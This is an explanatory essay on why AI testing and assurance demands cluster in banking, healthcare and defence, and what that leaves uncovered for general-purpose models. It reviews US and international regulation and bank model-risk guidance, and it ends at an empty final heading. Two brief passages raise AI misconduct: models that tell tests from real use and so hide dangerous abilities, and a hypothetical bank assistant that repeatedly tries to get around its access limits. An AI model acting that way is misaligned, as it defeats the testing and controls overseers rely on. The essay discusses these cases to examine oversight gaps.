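# Why AI safety demands concentrate in regulated sectors and what that leaves uncovered

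## Who can demand that an AI system be tested

AI assurance is the testing, auditing and documentation that give others evidence about how an AI system behaves. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it or an outside firm can do this work, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) allows for all three. In some sectors, including banking, healthcare and defence, somebody with power over the company requires this evidence through rules or contracts. The AI models used in these sectors also reach the public directly through chatbots and phone apps, where the law requires far fewer checks.

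The demand for testing often comes from a sector regulator, a public body with legal powers over one line of activity, such as banking or medical devices. It can supervise only the firms, products or activities that fall within a legal boundary called the regulatory perimeter. Legislators mostly drew these boundaries around activities, like taking deposits or selling a device that diagnoses disease, and they did so long before today's kind of AI existed.

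General-purpose AI fits badly within the boundaries of regulated sectors because one model can do many different tasks and companies build it into many different products. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and that others can integrate into a variety of systems, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Frontier risks are dangers that come from such a model's abilities or behaviour, whatever it is used for. Examples include hacking, help with weapons, and acting against instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "emerging risks", which also covers effects on jobs and human autonomy.

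The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. One company can be both. Where they are separate, as Wang and colleagues point out, a deployer can adapt a finished model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer need not know what the adaptation is for.

Since 29 September 2026, US federal documents have often called AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The new name does not mean a higher level of capability, because the executive order of that date adopted the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

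### Why the demands gather in some sectors

A regulator needs a legal basis to demand anything, and in banking and medicine that basis is old. Lending law applies to a loan decision whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model produced it, so bank examiners did not have to wait for an AI statute. These sector laws usually do not apply when a person at home asks a chatbot whether to consolidate her debts or what a rash might be. Whether a sector's rules apply often depends on a product's intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for, and the chatbot's maker has not offered it for those purposes. General consumer law still applies and forbids such things as deceptive claims, but it mostly operates after the fact.

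A regulator or buyer is also better able to demand testing if it can withhold approval or payment. A company that needs clearance to sell a device, or a signature before an army will pay, has to produce evidence while it can still affect the decision. A chatbot needs no federal permission to launch in the United States. The closest thing to such a requirement is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

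It can also be unclear whom to ask for testing. A bank is responsible for the loans it refuses, even if it bought the software that recommended the refusal. Responsibility for a chatbot used at home may be shared by the developer, a second company that put its own name and instructions on the model, and the user who wrote the request. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between general-purpose AI and older systems that did one job. It is probably the weakest of the contrasts, though, because many people use an app that the developer runs itself, which leaves one obvious company to sue.

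Whether anyone can demand a test also depends on the kind of harm. When a lender rejects people because of their race or a scanner misses a tumour, the law already recognises the injury and a tester can count the cases. Much of the harm a chatbot could do at home is harder to classify, such as poor advice that the user was free to ignore or a slowly growing dependence. With frontier risk, the victim may not be a customer or have agreed to anything, as when somebody uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network. Criminal law covers the break-in, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases, but that law is aimed at the intruder and doesn't require the developer to find out beforehand what the model can do.

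Bank examiners can read internal files, question staff and come back to see whether the bank has fixed a problem. No one routinely examines the chatbots people use at home in this way. The company keeps the conversations on its servers, and each user sees only her own. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which gives those companies some reason to test their systems. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that firms should be ready to explain how they track risks and what they have authorised their AI to do, and that prosecutors may give credit for a serious programme even if it failed. But the department also said that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance requires no particular testing method, and prosecutors use it only once they are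 already considering charges.

The last condition is a buyer with enough bargaining power to insist on testing. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed firms that sell AI assurance. The firms said they had trouble getting access to systems that their clients had bought from other developers. Some had solved this by writing access into the purchase contract. A defence ministry or a large hospital group can bargain for such a clause, but a person at home has to accept the standard terms or go without. Consumers' buying decisions also give businesses no clear signal about which risks to deal with, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the British technology department DSIT. In its focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, and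 worried about a limited range of risks.

It is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from law. The firms that the DRCF interviewed said regulation was important in driving demand, but they sell assurance and would gain from more regulation, and many of them named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying. DSIT found demand most developed in sectors that are sensitive to risk and already used assurance routinely. Either law or habit could explain that finding, and the two are hard to separate because decades of inspection help form an industry's habits.

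### One model, four routes

Suppose a company trains one general-purpose model that reaches people in four ways. A bank builds it into a lending agent that reads applications, asks for missing papers and recommends a decision. A manufacturer puts it in a product that helps hospital doctors read scans. A contractor uses it in a tool that drafts plans for military staff. Anyone can also download a phone app and talk to it. In the United States, the power to demand testing in each case is roughly as follows.

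| Route | Who can demand evidence | About what | Who can look at the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's lending agent | Bank examiners; the bank as buyer | Lawful and sound lending; the bank's control of the tool | The developer; the bank, as far as its contract allows |
| Hospital diagnostic product | The medical device regulator; the hospital as buyer | Safety and accuracy for the stated medical use | The developer; the manufacturer, as far as its contract allows |
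| Military planning tool | The defence department as buyer | Performance and security in the planned task | The developer; the department, as far as its contract allows |
| Phone app | No sector regulator before release; consumer authorities and courts after a harm | A misleading claim or a particular injury | The developer |

The last column changes little from row to row. Looking at the model itself can mean sending it any request, trying it without the safeguards that normally make it refuse, or examining its training data and inner workings. A deployer that rents the model over the internet typically gets the first of these and little else. Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access to information about AI systems was a barrier to their work. The companies under audit may withhold information because they worry about commercial confidentiality or the security of their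 systems.

Suppose the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's software, an ability its developer never planned for. The bank tests the lending agent on old loan applications, the manufacturer tests its product on scans with known diagnoses, and both systems pass. The military buyer may come closest to noticing the ability, since it cares about what runs on its own network, but its questions are about the planning tool. All three could test honestly and competently without finding the ability, which would also be in the phone app, where no regulator had asked for a test.

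### Testing a use and testing a model

The bank and the manufacturer each tested a particular use of AI. Wang and colleagues explain why this works well for systems that do one job. The developer holds back some data from training, for instance past cases whose outcome is known, and compares the system's answers with what really happened. The tester knows what task to test and what sort of input the system will receive, and another tester with the same data can repeat the test. A deployer can get some of the same benefits with a general-purpose model by specifying its job, instructions and tools, then testing the model in that setup.

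Testers have no clear target for accuracy when an AI system isn't built for a specific job. Developers train a language model largely to predict missing words, which doesn't determine what it should be accurate at. Testers therefore measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of made-up questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

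Wang and colleagues conclude from this that regulators should target the uses of a model and their effects. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and check computer code, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the model itself has to ignore these differences and can only target technical features like size or computing power, which predict harm poorly. They call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. Their argument amounts to a defence of the sector approach, and it is convincing for a lending agent, because a bank examiner would learn almost nothing from a model-wide score about who gets refused a loan.

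The argument is less convincing for hacking, where harm can occur outside any regulated use and the test has a target, since the model either breaks into the practice system or doesn't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) allows for both views, depending on the purpose of the policy. A legislator who wants to discourage misuse of a dangerous ability can sort developers by how their models score on tests of that ability. If the worry is that much of the economy relies on one model, the number of commercial users is a better guide. The two kinds of test therefore measure different things, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other. Testing the model also has a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

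The US government tests some AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main point of contact with AI companies on testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. This is much more access than a bank or hospital normally gets. However, it depends on agreements with developers, and a developer would not lose a licence for refusing to sign one.

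Later federal measures are similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a White House accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. Banks have similar controls, but the accord provides for no government examiner because it creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that it formalises industry self-regulation. A federal task force is now building a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents, but its first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,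 2026). Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning parts of it into law. The EU and some US states now impose duties directly on frontier developers.

How much this leaves uncovered depends on three things. The first is reach, meaning whether a sector's rules produce evidence about frontier risk or only about loans, scans and plans. The second is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while much the same risk remains. Selling an unregulated product does not prove arbitrage, because a company may sell to the general public because it has more potential customers there. The third is spillover, the effect of one sector's rules on products or users that those rules do not cover. A developer that fixes a fault because a bank complained might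 release the fix to everyone who uses the model, or only in the version that banks pay for.

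## How far AI rules and testing cluster in a few sectors

Measuring directly how far AI testing clusters in banks, hospitals and armed forces would require counting the tests in every sector, including those that companies run privately. Researchers have instead interviewed buyers, counted government documents and sorted legal provisions by whether a regulator could act on them. The results don't obviously agree. Finance has some of the most developed testing and a large share of the enforceable guidance, yet US federal AI documents mention it less than half as often as they mention education.

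### What buyers ask for

techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) covers five British sectors: justice and emergency services, finance, education, health and social care, and defence. techUK is a trade body for technology companies with around 1,000 members, and it describes all five sectors as safety-critical, highly regulated and cautious about risk. Even so, they differ a lot. Finance is comparatively advanced, which techUK puts down to long practice in managing the risks of financial models, duties to clients and a consolidated regulatory environment. Education is fragmented and short of resources. It serves more than nine million learners, but schools lack the capacity to check consistently what vendors tell them. Regulation probably doesn't produce much testing where nobody can pay for it, and techUK notes that health and defence have more resources for AI pilots than education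 and justice.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) covers intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the police in more depth. The study, from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, draws on published guidance and 15 interviews with government staff and suppliers, held between August and October 2025.

Rules were only one of several reasons the interviewees wanted assurance. An error could kill people, cause a miscarriage of justice or destroy public trust. Senior decision-makers needed to understand a system's limits before deployment. Money was short, so they also needed evidence that an AI system would be worth its cost. Some distrusted suppliers, who they felt were judging the safety of their own products. The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, had helped to focus discussions, though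 interviewees wanted more detail. Organisations turned to outside testers mainly because they lacked staff, money or specialist tools, or because they wanted an independent opinion.

Most of these reasons would apply equally to a supermarket that buys AI. The main exceptions are the severity of the possible errors and the written policy, which officials can cite when they ask a supplier for evidence.

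These organisations also vary widely in how well they test AI. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early and built their own checks because the outside market was still new. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published one of its tools, Bailo, which stores records of AI models and puts each record through a technical and a policy review. In the armed forces, interviewees called AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature", and they described shortages of technical staff and secure computing. One said people there saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Many police organisations are at an early stage and have no standard approach, although the police outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory. Karner and colleagues warn that some buyers may assume that everything they buy has already passed such checks.

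This evidence is a weak measure of demand across the economy. techUK based its paper on a series of events in June 2025 and chose the sectors itself. Neither study can show that demand is lower in other sectors, such as retail or advertising, because neither includes them for comparison. Fifteen interviews can show why people want assurance, but not how many organisations want it. Both papers also aim to help the British assurance market grow, which is some reason to look for demand.

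DSIT based its 2024 report on broader evidence, including a large industry survey and an economic analysis. According to a summary by Martin Cooper for BCS, the British professional body for computing, assurance is most mature in financial services, in life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and in connected and autonomous vehicles. Defence is not on the list. The report estimated that 524 firms in Britain supply AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. But the number of suppliers is weak evidence of how much testing an organisation like GCHQ does for itself, and the UK government says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the assurance market.

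### What US federal documents mention

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal AI documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They recorded which of 14 sectors and 24 AI risks each document mentioned, and whether it went into detail. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents, after a trial on six documents that compared several models with human experts.

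| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those mentions with detailed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Education | 220 | 32% | 24% |
| Healthcare and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Hung and colleagues then compared these counts with expert opinion about where AI could do most harm. The opinions came from a late 2025 survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).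 They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Finance had a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the reporting.

For each pair of a risk *i* and a sector *j*, Hung and colleagues calculate an "attention divergence":

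$$AD_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij} - 1}{4} - \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

Here *v* is the vulnerability rating. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the five-point scale to a 0-to-1 scale. The second fraction is the sector share, which is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk (*n<sub>i</sub>*) that also mention the sector (*n<sub>ij</sub>*). A positive result means the sector gets less attention than expected from its rating.

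In an example with invented numbers, experts rate hospitals 4 for some risk, which becomes (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. The risk appears in 200 documents, and 30 of them also mention hospitals, so the sector share is 0.15. The attention divergence is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. For a real pair, finance and fraud, the experts gave the maximum rating of 5, which becomes 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

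Hung and colleagues give each sector one score by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight and removes the minus signs, so too much attention would raise a sector's score just as too little does. Finance has the highest score of all 14 sectors. In a second version that also accounts for how detailed the documents are, finance and healthcare have the two widest gaps.

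The size of a gap means little on its own. A sector rated 5 would have a gap of zero only if every document about that risk mentioned the sector. If the experts rated all 14 sectors 5, every document would have to discuss all 14 to close the gaps. Hung and colleagues accept that expert ratings and document coverage are not really comparable, and use the scores only to rank sectors.

Another problem with the ratings is that experts may have counted regulation as a source of vulnerability. One participant attributed finance's vulnerability partly to its "regulatory exposure from AI system failures". If other experts reasoned the same way, strict rules would have raised the sector's vulnerability rating and made the shortage of attention look larger.

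### Why a low count can go with strict rules

The low counts for finance and healthcare do not necessarily contradict the idea that AI rules concentrate there, because the counts come from AGORA, an archive of laws and policies that directly address AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the archive says that it excludes laws of general applicability, such as securities regulation and civil rights law. For instance, AGORA would include a new regulation that applied the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI, but not the Act itself. When a bank examiner relies on ordinary lending law to question an AI system, the count therefore doesn't reflect it. Finance could even have a low count because older rules already cover much of what AI does there, so legislators felt less need to write new ones.

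The archive also aims to include every federal AI bill since 2020, whether or not Congress passed it, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a rule that banks must follow. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which displays the same classifications, warns that the archive consists mostly of proposed documents from US government bodies.

How the archive divides documents probably raises the figure for national security. The Emerging Technology Observatory splits the annual defence act, a huge law with AI provisions scattered through it, into many separate documents, and Hung and colleagues give every document equal weight. The documents they count include a section about hydrology research fellowships at the National Weather Service and an act that sets up AI training for government procurement staff. Neither looks much like a demand to test a system. However, the archive lacks classified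 documents, so the true volume of national security rules could be higher.

The study therefore does not refute the premise that demands for testing cluster in regulated sectors, and Hung and colleagues say a high score does not prove weak oversight. It does show that new federal writing about AI has concentrated on the government and the military. Hung and colleagues still think the gap in finance and healthcare is worth investigating, because AI may create problems there that general rules don't fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain.

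These documents say little about frontier risk, whatever the sector. Only 123 of the 684 mention AI with dangerous capabilities, and 40 of those describe measures against it in any detail. AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals is mentioned in 38, and risks from AI systems interacting with each other in nine. The count ends in January 2026, so it excludes later steps such as the White House accord that September.

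The experts in the Delphi survey placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Sector rules usually place duties on the banks, hospitals and device makers that stand between developers and the public.

### Guidance with a regulator behind it

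*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions and records how much force each one has, which comes closer to showing who can demand evidence. Its "middle powers" are places that matter in AI governance but have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Kenya. The study leaves out the United States, China and all defence rules.

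The paper found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI, containing 382 provisions on assessing risks, testing systems, banning certain uses and reporting incidents. Only 25 of the documents dealt with a single sector, and they held 97 of the provisions. The other three quarters or so of the provisions were in documents not limited to one sector.

Financial documents contain a disproportionate share of the recommendations backed by enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues call a recommendation "enforceable soft law" if the body that issued it also has enforcement powers. They found 55 such provisions, of which 15 (27%) were in four financial documents, from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Those four were about 4% of all the documents. A fifth financial document, from India, had none because an advisory committee wrote it rather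 than the financial supervisor.

None of the five is a statute. Schwab and colleagues think the four influence firms because a financial supervisor already has the firms on its register and talks to them regularly. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next meeting. In the Emirates, a licensed institution that disregards the central bank's guidance risks its licence. The explanation is plausible, but the study mostly examined legal texts and didn't observe whether banks changed their behaviour.

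Healthcare accounts for only eight of the 97 sectoral provisions, all from Singapore, and no education document met the study's criteria. In this sample, enforceable guidance clusters in finance rather than in regulated sectors generally. That may not hold elsewhere, since the researchers chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising. They also usually counted each section of a document as one provision, so a regulator that divides its guidance into many short sections appears more active.

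Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for evaluating a general-purpose model, three in Singapore and one in Britain, and no regulator can enforce them. The enforceable provisions all apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

### Duties that keep their original trigger

A regulator that extends an old duty to AI usually keeps the event that triggers it. For example, a bank's duty to report suspected fraud applies whether or not the fraudster used a language model, but it doesn't cover a model failure that involves no fraud. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, eight of which used existing channels for financial crime, cyber incidents, data protection or online safety. An AI incident that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger none of these duties, however serious it is.

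Suppose a bank's AI assistant repeatedly tries to get around the limits on its access, and the bank's controls stop it each time. No customer has lost money, no personal data has leaked and the service has kept running, so under duties of this kind the bank would have nothing to report. Other banks that use the same model might never hear about the attempts, though they would have good reason to want to know.

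A few regulators have begun to change what triggers a report. Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India has added AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws to the events that organisations must report to its computer emergency team within six hours. Both changes concern people who use AI to cause harm, so neither would cover the bank's misbehaving assistant.

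South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to tell the supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the whole financial system has happened or may happen. But the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty for failing to report, and a bank that had already stopped the AI assistant involved might not consider the incident serious enough to report.

Even with a better trigger for reporting, each report would cover only one firm. If the same model fault appeared at ten banks, each bank would see only its own case. Schwab and colleagues found no document in the twenty jurisdictions that creates a body to combine such reports across sectors. The closest provision calls for a supervisor to keep an overall picture of the models its licensed firms use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

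## US banks: model checks that leave out generative AI

The best-known US instructions for testing banks' models are in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a version that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. The most detailed testing instructions in American banking therefore don't apply to the general-purpose models that banks and the public both use.

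In these documents, a "model" is a method, with or without AI, that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong, or because the bank uses a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. The main defence is model validation, in which people who did not build the model check that it is sound and fit for its stated purpose.

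### How a bank checks a credit-scoring model

For example, a bank might want to predict which car-loan customers will fall 90 days behind on their payments within two years. The figures here are invented, but the steps come from the 2011 guidance.

The bank keeps an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The new model's entry lists its purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people who built and validated it, and the dates of past and planned checks. Its stated purpose is to estimate the risk on car loans of up to $40,000. If a manager later wants to use it for small-business loans, the validators have to review it again for that new use.

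Validators then examine the design and the data. They ask why the builders chose income, existing debts and missed payments as inputs, and whether another method would work as well. The builders used 60,000 loans that the bank made from 2018 to 2021, nearly all through branches. If half of today's applicants come through a website, those loans may be a poor guide to the online applicants. Validators also change the inputs slightly to see how much the estimate moves. A model whose estimate jumps from 4% to 9% when an applicant's income falls by 1% is unstable, and the bank should restrict or rebuild it.

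Validators then compare the model's predictions with outcomes. In back-testing, they use loans from a period that the builders did not use, here 10,000 loans from 2023 whose first two years are over. The builders may also have set aside some loans from their own years as a test, but the supervisors did not accept that as a substitute. Those loans went through the same economy as the ones used to build the model.

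| Risk group | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Expected range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28 to 52 | 43 |
| Second | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 72 to 108 | 97 |
| Third | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 99 to 141 | 131 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 100 to 140 | 171 |

For a group of *n* loans with a predicted default rate *p*, the expected range is

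$$np \pm 1.96\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

If the prediction is right, the actual number should fall inside this range about 95% of the time. For the highest-risk group, *np* is 120 and the second term is about 20, so the range is about 100 to 140, but the bank's actual number was 171.

The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the actual default rate rises from group to group. That is enough if the bank uses the score only to decide which applications an officer reads first. But if it uses the score to set interest rates, it has 51 more defaults than it priced for, which cost it $408,000 at $8,000 each. The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently, but many default together in a recession, so validators have to work out whether the error came from the model or the economy. The test covers only people who got a loan, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused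 would have repaid.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, and the 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year. It includes tracking how often staff overrule the model. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model predicts that 15% of them, or 45, will default, but only 12 do. If that keeps happening, the officers have information that the model lacks, and the bank should probably revise the model.

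All of this depends on what the supervisors call "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need to know both statistics and lending, and they need enough authority to get a model rejected if its faults are too severe to fix. They write up their work in enough detail for an outsider to follow, so a visiting examiner can read and question it.

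### What changed in April 2026

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC sent the same text to its banks with Bulletin 2026-13. The main checks remain, but banks have much more freedom over how and when to do them. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the old and new guidance point by point.

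| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules drop out |
| Which banks | All those under the Federal Reserve and OCC, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
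| Models bought from a vendor | Obtain the vendor's development evidence and test results; plan for losing the vendor | Understand and monitor the model; no explicit call for a contingency plan |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Departing from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does things an ordinary community bank doesn't. An online lender with $5 billion in assets that leaves every decision to a model would be an obvious candidate. Sullivan & Cromwell think the $30 billion figure comes from the OCC's dividing line for community banks.

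The agencies' promise not to criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance goes further, although a footnote still lets them act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If an examiner finds that a bank never back-tested its car-loan model, she has to connect the missing test to a problem such as an unlawful loan refusal or dangerous losses before she can criticise the bank. That connection is harder to make early, when the test would be most useful. The American agencies have given up in writing some of the informal influence that Schwab and colleagues saw in financial guidance elsewhere. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the risks that AI creates, wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make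 it harder to criticise banks.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws older material, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Credit scoring still falls under the new text, which covers traditional statistics and any AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

The agencies say they left out the other kinds because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion probably changes little for some tools. The 2011 text covered only methods with numerical output, so a chatbot that drafts letters may never have counted as a model, though the supervisors wanted a rigorous control process for more qualitative tools too. The exclusion matters more for a language model that reads an application and estimates a 7% chance of default, because under the old definition a bank would have had good reason to validate that system like any other credit model.

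Although the guidance excludes generative AI, the agencies tell banks in a footnote to use their general risk management and governance to choose controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell read this as holding generative AI to the same broad expectations as a bank's other activities. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners can make do with their existing tools.

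*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers have to sort out the problems of agentic AI by themselves. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but the percentage means little without the starting number, and very few people used such systems in 2021. According to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

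Stanley and Harker are right that the duty survives, but a general duty doesn't name a test or give an examiner anything specific to look for in the bank's file. After April, a large bank had detailed instructions for checking a formula that ranks car loans but no comparable ones for an agent that might approve those loans. Still, the agencies should not necessarily have applied the old checks to agents unchanged, since some would have produced reports full of numbers that mean very little.

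In April the agencies also said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request asks the public for comments and creates no duties. As of 9 July 2026, it was still only planned, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA.

### New handbooks for examiners

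The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which contains a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other kinds.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners "may" use it, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, the bank should manage that as a credit problem.

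The OCC groups sixteen components under six headings, which it calls pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
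| Oversight | Who watches the system and who is accountable | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls can increase with the consequences of a failure and the authority the bank hands over, while technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which defines models by their complexity and excludes fixed rules, even though a fixed rule that moves money can do a lot of damage.

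*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two levels of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank acts on it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. A bank might require approval for refusing loans but only monitoring for answering questions about opening hours. The framework also lets banks adapt older validation methods to systems that give different answers to the same question or that an outside company keeps updating.

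Much of the November text is worded as optional. It mostly describes what a bank "may" do or how its controls "could" increase, whereas in 2011 the supervisors wrote what banks "should" do. Morrison Foerster still thinks the framework is useful to banks as a guide to what examiners might consider, and a bank that knows the likely questions has some reason to prepare answers. If the answers are poor, though, the examiner still has to show a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

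State supervisors had acted seven weeks earlier. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, published a handbook for state examiners who assess AI. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the handbook contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The handbook includes generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

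The state handbook could cover many firms that the April guidance barely affects. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, according to Pape. Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets. The handbook also covers non-banks, which makes it a little harder for a lender to avoid questions about its AI by operating without a bank charter. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Like the OCC's framework, the handbook is a resource for examiners, and how much testing it leads to will depend on how they use it.

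### A lending agent under the same checks

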